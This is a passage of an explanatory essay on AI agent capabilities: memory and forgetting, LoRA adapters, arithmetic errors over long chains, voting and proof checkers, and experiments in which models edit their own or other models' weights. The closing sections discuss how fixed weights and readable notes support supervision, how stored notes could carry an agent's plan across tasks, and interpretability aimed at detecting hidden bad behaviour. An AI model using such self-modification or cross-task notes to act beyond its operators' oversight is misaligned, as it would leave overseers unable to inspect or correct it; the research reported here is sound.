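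These scores understate how much the agents got right, because one mistake can fail a whole task. With its full history, GPT-5-mini got 58% of the individual purchases right. If its errors were independent, it would get all six purchases in a task right about 4% of the time. The travel plans have 30 slots for each traveller and would be difficult even with perfect memory. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better, but He and colleagues report that systems with nearly perfect scores on older memory tests did poorly on theirs.

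Older tests mostly consist of direct questions about past conversations, so the agent can tell from the question what to look for. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) has 400 tasks in which the agent must work out for itself which past details matter. The histories in *AMA-Bench* (2026) consist of an agent's own actions and their results. Existing systems did badly on it, partly because searching for similar text often misses what caused what. A new system that records causes got 57% of the answers right.

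Other tests cover outdated entries. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent has to act on the latest value of something that has changed, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents avoid using memories that later events have made invalid. An exact store makes this problem worse in one way, because it preserves the old entry as accurately as the new one.

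People also misplace notes and forget to take them, but someone who wrote a note on Monday often remembers on Friday that it exists and roughly what it was for. A new instance of an agent knows only what is in its context, so it needs an index or a habit of searching. However, it can search thousands of pages in seconds, and the notes don't degrade over time.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

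Training could make a memory permanent and remove the need to search for it. But training on something new can also make a network forget what it learned earlier, as a toy network with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can illustrate.

The network answers question A with *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the correct answer is 2. After training, both weights are 1. Training then moves on to question B, which the network answers with *w*₁ alone. The correct answer to B is 3, so the training program raises *w*₁ to 3. It leaves *w*₂ at 1 because *w*₂ has no effect on B. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has changed from 2 to 4.

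The network could have given both correct answers with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1. Training on B alone doesn't find these values because mistakes on A are no longer penalized. The same can happen in a large network, whose weights serve many skills, even if it has plenty of spare capacity.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If question A stays in the training data, the error on A pushes *w*₂ down until both answers are right. A company that trained a model can replay a sample of its original data, but someone who has only the weights has to find a substitute for that data.

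Keeping old data for retraining can be impractical. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. The company introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and the machines produced so much sensor data that storing all of it and retraining repeatedly would often be infeasible. Continual learning methods, which are designed to learn new things without losing the old, lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included simply training further on new data. A language model has a far wider range of abilities to preserve than these maintenance models. Retention is still a research problem for language models too, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a new method for it.

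### Small added modules

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small module that modifies their effect. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It replaces a table of weights *W* with

*W* + (*a*/*r*) · *BA*

Here *a* is a fixed scale, and *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank *r* of 16, the adapter contains 16 · (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

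Removing the adapter restores the old network exactly, but while the adapter is active, it affects old tasks as well as new ones. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained with LoRA forgets less than one trained on all its weights, but also learns less.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information an adapter can hold using sequences of 64 random tokens, a method Morris and colleagues had applied to whole networks. On a very small network, adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when the whole network was trained. Among adapters of about the same size, those on the feed-forward parts stored 3.06 bits per parameter and those on the attention parts stored 2.03.

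At those rates, an adapter with 100 million parameters could hold 25 to 43 megabytes. The full text of a million-token context takes up about half a megabyte at four bits a token, so the adapter could hold 50 to 85 of them. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters and its adapter had only about a million.

Capacity is therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect, but filling it is slow. An adapter on a model with half a billion parameters memorized 93% of 1,600 random sequences after 16,000 training steps of 64 sequences each, or about 640 passes over every sequence. The sequences total roughly 100,000 tokens, which a large context window would hold after a single reading. Tan and colleagues were measuring capacity rather than speed, so fewer passes might have been enough. Real text is also easier to learn than random tokens.

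What an adapter retains also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training records for a task. When the adapter trained on the written answers, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. When it trained by reinforcement, producing its own answers and receiving rewards for good ones, it stored none. It almost never guessed a secret, so it never received a reward for one. An agent that learned from its daily work through rewards alone might get better at the work without remembering a customer's account number.

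### Every task starts from the same weights

Most deployed models don't learn from use in this way. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which appeared that September. The next improvement came two months later in a separate version, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade.

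The leading models of late 2026 also seem to keep their weights fixed during use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its model as updating its weights while people use it. GPT-6 Astra comes closest to remembering its own work, but it relies on notes and searchable records stored outside the weights. Developers can train a later version on records of earlier use, but that produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged.

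An instance that spends Tuesday learning the quirks of a company's software therefore doesn't change the model's weights. A new instance on Wednesday starts with those same weights, and it knows what happened on Tuesday only if it can read a record. This is one of the clearest cases in which people still have the advantage, because a human employee in the same job improves without trying to and rarely loses unrelated skills, such as arithmetic, in the process.

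Good records can close much of the gap. An agent with a year of well-organised notes may know more about the company's past decisions than anyone who works there. But notes hold only what someone could put into words, which makes it hard to pass on a skill that depends on thousands of small adjustments. The agent also has to reread the notes every session, which takes up part of its context.

Fixed weights also make an agent easier to supervise. Every new instance starts from the version that the developer tested, and whatever it has learned since then is in text that people can read, correct or delete. To pursue a plan across separate tasks, an agent would need stored notes that lasted between them, and its operators could inspect those notes. The test results are less informative about an agent with a large memory, though, because six months of notes can change its behavior even if its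 weights stay the same.

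## Exact calculation and long chains of steps

An agent can have all the right information in its context and still miscalculate. It can add two long numbers incorrectly even though the chips that run it almost never make arithmetic errors.

When someone asks a model for 347 + 231, the chip carries out the network's own arithmetic rather than adding those two numbers directly. "578" gets the highest probability only if training has shaped the weights that way. If the weights make a wrong answer more probable, the chip produces that wrong answer even though its own arithmetic is correct.

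### How a network adds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for the parts that do addition. Three of the models read a three-digit number as a single token, but their feed-forward layers contained largely separate groups of units for the ones, the tens and the hundreds.

To check that these groups produce the digits, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the groups' activity between problems. They gave a model 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the ones group with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573. In the smaller of two Llama 3 models, a swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger model, at 15–34%, so the models only partly separate the digits.

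Baeumel and colleagues cite two other accounts of the process from other researchers. In one, many units each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one pathway and works out its last digit along another. The accounts may all be partly right, since they concern different models and different levels of detail.

None of them matches the method children learn at school, which starts at the right and carries from column to column. Carrying is awkward for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A model that answers immediately has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

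### Where long additions go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models to add pairs of random numbers and write only the answer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Each was tested on 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

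Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one were shifted a few places. In the second, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

Misalignment seems to come partly from how numbers are split up for the model. GPT-5's software groups digits in threes from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two groups of three and a single leftover digit. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, and sometimes did better on a longer sum than on a shorter one.

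Carry mistakes looked more like independent errors. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, close to the threshold for a carry, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 19 such columns. A model that got each of them wrong 1% of the time would get all 19 right about 83% of the time.

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code. The model did far better because it usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum. It still made some mistakes because it didn't use the tool or miscopied its answer.

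These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the leading models of late 2026. The newer models may well do better, especially with time to think. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and found addition almost solved. Multiplication and division were much harder. Models with little or no thinking did very poorly on them, while models that thought at length did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. (Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but couldn't rule out hidden tools in the commercial ones.)

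A model generating 50 tokens a second takes roughly two to ten minutes to write 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. That is probably faster than a person multiplying two 15-digit numbers on paper, who has to work out 225 products of single digits and add them up. But the model uses far more computation than a calculator. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights would carry out about two quadrillion exact operations over 10,000 tokens to produce one product, which may be wrong.

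Some of this weakness comes from design choices that developers could change. Kreitner and colleagues represented each number as a single token containing the binary digits a processor uses. Even small models trained on this format learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Developers have had little reason to make this change for arithmetic alone, since a model with tools can use a calculator.

### How errors add up

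A wrong sum matters more when later steps depend on it. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step goes right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The first two steps both go right with probability *p* · *p*, and the whole task succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*^*n*

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set *p*^*n* = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. Then *n* · ln *p* = ln 0.5, so

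*n*(half) = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 196 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 14% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer with the same 50% chance of success. Improving single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% can therefore turn a model that usually fails a 196-step task into one that usually completes it, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this argument to explain how the length of tasks that models can finish may grow exponentially while their scores on short tests barely improve.

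The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes has a tenth of the effective error rate, so it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the task, but experiments have shown that it changes for some models.

### What happens in long runs

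Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without thinking, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

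Part of the decline came from the longer context. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A network that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns with an error-free record, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

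With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their thinking text didn't refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier turns from the context helped.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. Few people would have an 80% chance of getting the right total if they added up 2,176 numbers by hand, so the weak form of the exact-computation premise already held on this task in 2025.

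A running total is a fairly easy test because the numbers can be added in any order or in separate groups. The MD5 algorithm is a harder test, which turns text into a 128-bit fingerprint by scrambling four numbers through 64 rounds. The rounds must be done in order because each one depends on the exact result of the one before.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5 with tools that did the arithmetic exactly. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four numbers from each call to the next. With 99% accuracy per call, it would get all 196 right about 14% of the time.

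On servers run by the company Fireworks, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 of those (62%) were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs gave no answer because the model stopped early or repeated itself, or because Pai and Xian stopped the run during development. Only 20% of all 105 runs succeeded. On servers run by another company, Groq, both completed runs were wrong and 71 more gave no answer. The weights were the same, so the difference came from how each company ran the model.

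One such difference was whether the model could still read its earlier thinking on the next turn. When the servers removed that thinking, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Other failed runs mostly contained bookkeeping errors. The model put the four numbers in the wrong order or left out a step, and seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48. Exact tools don't fix this weakness, because the model still has to give each tool the right input.

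In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested more models on a wider range of problems. They gave 15 open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, written procedures in which each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier results. The models had no tools. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps. Accuracy was also 24 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back than when it could use only the most recent ones. In longer procedures, models more often skipped steps or gave no answer.

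These averages don't fit the simple formula. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps means about 91% per step, and at that rate only about 0.015% of the 95-step procedures would succeed. The mismatch is probably because the averages combine strong models with weak ones and easy procedures with hard ones. Accuracy was 35 points higher on procedures made up of additions and subtractions than on those made up of multiplications and divisions, which could produce numbers nearly 200 digits long. The same average can therefore include a strong model that may get through all 95 steps of an easy procedure and a weak one that fails almost at once on a hard one. This makes a single error rate for "AI" a poor predictor of how a particular model will do on a particular task.

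The study did not include the leading commercial models, and several of the 15 it tested were small. Its results are good evidence that a computer program doesn't automatically follow instructions exactly, but weaker evidence about what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

### Repair by voting

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by repeating the work and comparing the results. Suppose three copies of a model each do a step with an independent 1% chance of error, and the majority answer wins. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

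3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, using three times as much computation. The chance of completing 196 steps correctly rises from 14% to 94%, and the number of steps that can be completed with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to about 2,300.

The copies have to vote on each step. If each copy completes all 196 steps separately and they vote only on the final answer, each has a 14% chance of being right, and the chance that at least two are right is about 5%. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on finished answers helped very little.

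*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier tests had found that leading models could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

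They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, and made a fresh call for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no earlier mistakes or long history could confuse the model. They sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

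1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If the model makes an error in one step in a thousand, roughly its rate in shorter answers, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion steps. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99.9%, whereas without voting it would be practically zero. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so tasks many times longer need only a few more votes per step.

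The system completed the puzzle without an error, partly because it discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format. In such responses, the model's reasoning had often gone wrong, and different samples were more likely to contain the same mistake. Discarding them made the errors more independent, as the formula requires.

Independence matters more than the number of votes. Suppose all the copies make the same mistake in one step out of a thousand. No amount of voting will correct it, and the half-success length can't exceed 693 steps. (Copies that work as a team can share errors for the same reason.)

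*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces on each side, it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy for the models, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few positions wrong more than half the time. Voting over repeated samples makes errors at those positions more likely. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right and sampling stops when one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With a required lead of five, it wins only 12% of the time.

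The difficult positions differed between models, so a vote among different models might avoid some of the shared errors. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead when samples disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice that a move led to trouble. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves. When it handled each move in isolation, it failed beyond 11 pieces.

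### Programs and proof checkers

In all these experiments, the model had to carry out the steps itself. An agent with a code interpreter can avoid most of those steps by writing a program. A program that solves the Towers of Hanoi is about ten lines long, and a processor runs a million moves in around a second. In the formula, *n* is now the number of decisions needed to write the program, which stays the same however many disks there are. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models which failed to write out long solutions could write a program that produced them.

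An agent can therefore regain the exactness of the hardware by using a tool. But the model has to call the tool, give it the right input and copy the output correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b sometimes failed at these steps. An agent can reduce copying errors by having one program pass its results directly to the next. People can also use computers this way, but they write code and read its output much more slowly.

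A program can only carry out steps that someone can specify exactly. Mathematical proofs used to be difficult for programs because they consist mostly of arguments rather than calculations. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, and one bad step can invalidate all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in proofs with plausible-sounding text.

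Lean, a programming language for mathematics, reveals such gaps. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it with an error message, and the model can try again.

This changes the mathematics of long chains. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and the checker catches every error, the model needs 1/*p* attempts per step on average, and *n*/*p* attempts for the whole proof. For example, with *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, an unchecked proof has a chance of 1 in 2^1000 of being correct, while a checked one takes about 2,000 attempts. The errors cost time but don't remain in the result. (A real search is harder than this, since a valid step can still lead to a dead end.)

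By September 2026, Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). No person has written a logical argument that long alone. With an average of one undetected error per million lines, the chance of getting all 13 million right would be about two in a million.

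The checker is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and allowed it to accept a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem only a few lines long. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and anyone can recheck existing proofs with the corrected version. A flaw in a checker can affect many proofs at once, but it is much easier to find and fix than separate mistakes in thousands of manuscripts.

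### Whether it was the right problem

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much a proof checker can guarantee and what people still have to do. The hypothesis concerns the problem of finding out whether any combination of true and false values for *n* variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts, so each additional variable doubles the work. Computer scientists knew of faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that no method could avoid this.

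On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The company published a manuscript and a Lean version. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check what the formal statement says, even when a machine has checked the proof.

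Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the theorem states what its author intended. Suppose a theorem about whole numbers mistakenly requires a number to be both above 5 and below 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

The computer scientist Szeider made this check the next day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean statement did express the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the manuscript's. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

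Szeider also worked out when the new method starts to save time, which the manuscript didn't mention. The version that achieves the main result tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a formula. The refutation matters a great deal to theorists because it removes the basis for every result that assumed the hypothesis, but this method won't solve scheduling problems any faster. The proof would have passed the checker even if nobody had asked about practical use.

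The same gap exists in ordinary work, usually with no one like Szeider to investigate it. Suppose a company asks an agent which of its shops are losing money, and the agent writes a program that counts refunds as sales. The program adds up every figure correctly but gives the wrong answer. Running it again produces the same totals, and other copies of the model may make the same mistake. A test would catch it only if the test included a refund. People make such mistakes in spreadsheets too, though an employee who has worked in one of the shops might notice that the result looks wrong.

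When a plan involves other people, many of its steps have no checker. An agent can't run a program to confirm that a supplier will keep a promise or that an official will believe an explanation, and it may not get a second attempt. The original formula applies again to these steps. If a plan depends on twenty of them, each with an independent 95% chance of success and no way to recover from a failure, it will succeed about 36% of the time, even if all the calculations in between are exact.

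## Whether a network can edit its own weights

An agent that could edit its own weights could store new knowledge there instead of looking it up in its notes, and could correct its bad habits so that a checker had fewer mistakes to catch. Sotala expected that a digital mind with access to its source code might improve itself in such ways. In his simplest example, an AI finds a paper about a better version of an algorithm it uses and switches to the new version.

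A language model has source code too, but the code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights. An agent that replaced the multiplication routine with a faster one would get the same answers sooner. To get better answers from the network itself, it would usually have to change the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote or labelled.

This makes Sotala's condition, that the mind must "understand its own architecture", harder to meet than it sounds. A language model can state how many layers it has and how they connect without being able to identify which weights make it bad at long division. Sotala thought developers could try to build a system that was easy to modify, but they chose a method that works without anyone understanding the result.

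He also described a cruder approach that suits networks better. A mind could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test them all for a long time and delete the ones that got worse. This requires far less understanding, but only works with a good test.

### Three kinds of change

| Change | What it takes | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one stored fact | Write access to the weights, a way to find the right ones, and questions about the fact and its neighbours | Unrelated facts shift, or related ones stay out of date |
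| Training further on chosen data | Write access, training hardware, suitable examples and a test of success | The network forgets other things, or learns to do well on the test without learning what the test was for |
| Redesigning the architecture | New code and usually a new training run, with all the data and hardware that requires | The old weights don't fit the new design, or a design that worked in small trials fails at full size |

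Redesigning the architecture mostly means building a new model. The other two changes keep the existing network, so they are closer to what Sotala had in mind. Both require access that a deployed agent normally lacks, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights on their own servers, and using a model doesn't give anyone permission to alter its weights.

### Editing a single fact

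Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, cite several methods that look for the weights behind an individual fact and change them directly. The basic idea follows from the picture of feed-forward layers as tables of keys and values. Suppose a list of numbers *k* stands for a company's head office, and a table of weights *W* turns it into *Wk*, which makes the network say "Leeds". The company moves, and an editor wants the output to be *v*, which makes the network say "Bristol". The smallest change that does this is

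*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the edit also affects every other key that overlaps with *k*. For another key *q*, the output moves by

(*v* − *Wk*) · (*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*)

If the keys have nothing in common, *k* · *q* is zero and the edit doesn't change the answer. In a table with 16,384 inputs, two random keys of equal length typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128, so one edit moves an unrelated answer by less than 1% of the size of the edit. The total disturbance grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. It is typically about a quarter of the size of one edit after 1,000 random edits, and more than three quarters after 10,000. Keys for related facts overlap more than random ones, so a fact about another company in Leeds is at greater risk.

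An editor can reduce the damage by allowing only changes that don't affect a set of protected keys. Zweiger and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy for forgetting. It can't protect everything, because a table with 16,384 inputs can hold at most 16,384 independent keys, and protecting all of them would leave no way to change anything.

An edit can also be too narrow. The network may answer "Bristol" when asked for the head office, but still place the headquarters in Yorkshire or recommend a hotel in Leeds to a visitor. A person who heard about the move would work out most of these consequences when they came up, and a model that read about it in its context probably would too. This is a good reason to keep facts that change often in a file.

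### Writing its own training data

Further training can teach a model those consequences if the training text states them. Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training text, called a self-edit. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it, and an ordinary training program then trains a small adapter on the list. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

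A second loop trains the model to write better lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program trains and tests a separate version of the model on each list. The program then trains the model to write lists like the ones that worked best.

The model tested was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning one passage at a time and after learning 200 passages together.

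| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the second loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after the second loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds of practice, a small model wrote training text for itself that was at least as useful as text from the much larger GPT-4.1. But it still got more than half the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could fully understand them when they were in its context.

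SEAL also did well on visual puzzles, where a still smaller model chose its own training settings and ways to vary the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it practised. But the final test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because they knew good settings would solve them, and settings chosen by people solved all eight.

When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. Each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because the program had to train and test a model, so the 250 in one round would take two to three hours if run one at a time. Every passage came with questions and correct answers, which an agent learning from its daily work wouldn't usually have.

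*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL and defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system updates itself. That definition could include rewriting the software around the model, but the paper limits self-edits to training data and settings, as SEAL does, and a fixed program uses them to update the weights. In both systems, the model has some control over what it learns, but people designed the method of learning.

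### Changing weights by reasoning about them

In November 2026, two groups had models change weights without training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 800 million parameters. Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run the model on practice problems. It found a pattern that two layers produced when the model was about to loop, and removed that pattern from their output.

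If *u* is a list of numbers with length 1 that stands for the pattern, an edit of this type is

*W*(new) = *W* − *α* *uu*ᵀ*W*

The term *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the output that lies along *u*. Setting *α* to 1 removes this part, and setting *α* to 0.05 weakens it by 5%. Astra's edit changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back online.

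The sixfold gain looks smaller next to the model's normal settings. Its developers warn that it tends to loop when thinking is on, and they leave thinking off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a replication by Jonathan Coletti that tested both settings:

| Version | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

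The edit therefore raised the best available score by about 4 points but slightly harmed the model in its default setting. With thinking off, the edited model also lost 1.4 points on simpler mathematics and 1.7 on following instructions. Astra had much less success with a small Google model that rarely looped. Its best edit raised that model's score from 6.8% to 7.7%, and Astra described the gain as not established.

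In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a good human researcher could have done the same work. Takehi and colleagues also report that Astra could read a tiny network's 17,253 weights without tools and tell which game the network had learned to play. Goedecke points out that the inputs had labels such as "agent" and corresponded to squares on the board, so a few lines of code can turn the weights into a recognizable map of the game. An AI that can do a skilled researcher's work in a day is still useful, because people can run it on many models at once.

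Astra worked on a different, much smaller network, whereas each model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) worked on a copy of itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and to graded answers, allowed each model 20 test runs, and blocked any form of training.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, found that most of its failures were unfinished answers. In the main experiment, it had eight sessions to find an improvement. It submitted an edit in three and stopped without submitting one in the other five. The best edit changed one setting in every layer of a certain type. This setting affects how quickly the layer's running memory of the text fades. Accuracy on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers reached the length limit.

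The smaller models did much worse. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its score on new problems from 47.5% to zero, even though its own tests had gone badly.

Fan and colleagues also had the 27-billion-parameter model repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one of the copy's weight tables with large random numbers, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The model found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical weight in that table, and limited the extreme values there and in 19 other tables. This raised accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the model's change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55%, so its changes to the 19 undamaged tables had lowered accuracy.

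This is real self-modification, and the model only had to find one fault and test a fix, without understanding most of its own workings. But a fault that makes answers run on forever, or a weight a thousand times too large, is unusually easy to find. When a model is bad at judging whether a business plan will work, its weights show no such obvious cause. Nobody has shown that either group's edits gave a model new mathematical knowledge.

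### How well anyone understands the weights

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how networks produce their answers, used to aim for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year toward work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting bad behavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

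A network is hard to understand fully, partly because it appears to represent more concepts than it has separate places for. Suppose it has to represent three concepts with only two numbers. It can place them 120 degrees apart on a circle, but each concept then overlaps with the other two. Someone reading the weights will see connections among all three, even if two never occur in the same text and the connection between them does nothing.

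In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such accidental connections interference weights and explain that even a perfect list of a network's concepts wouldn't remove them. Anthropic's researchers had found many apparent connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between concepts that were never active together in millions of tokens. To study such connections in detail, Turner and colleagues had to train a single-layer network.

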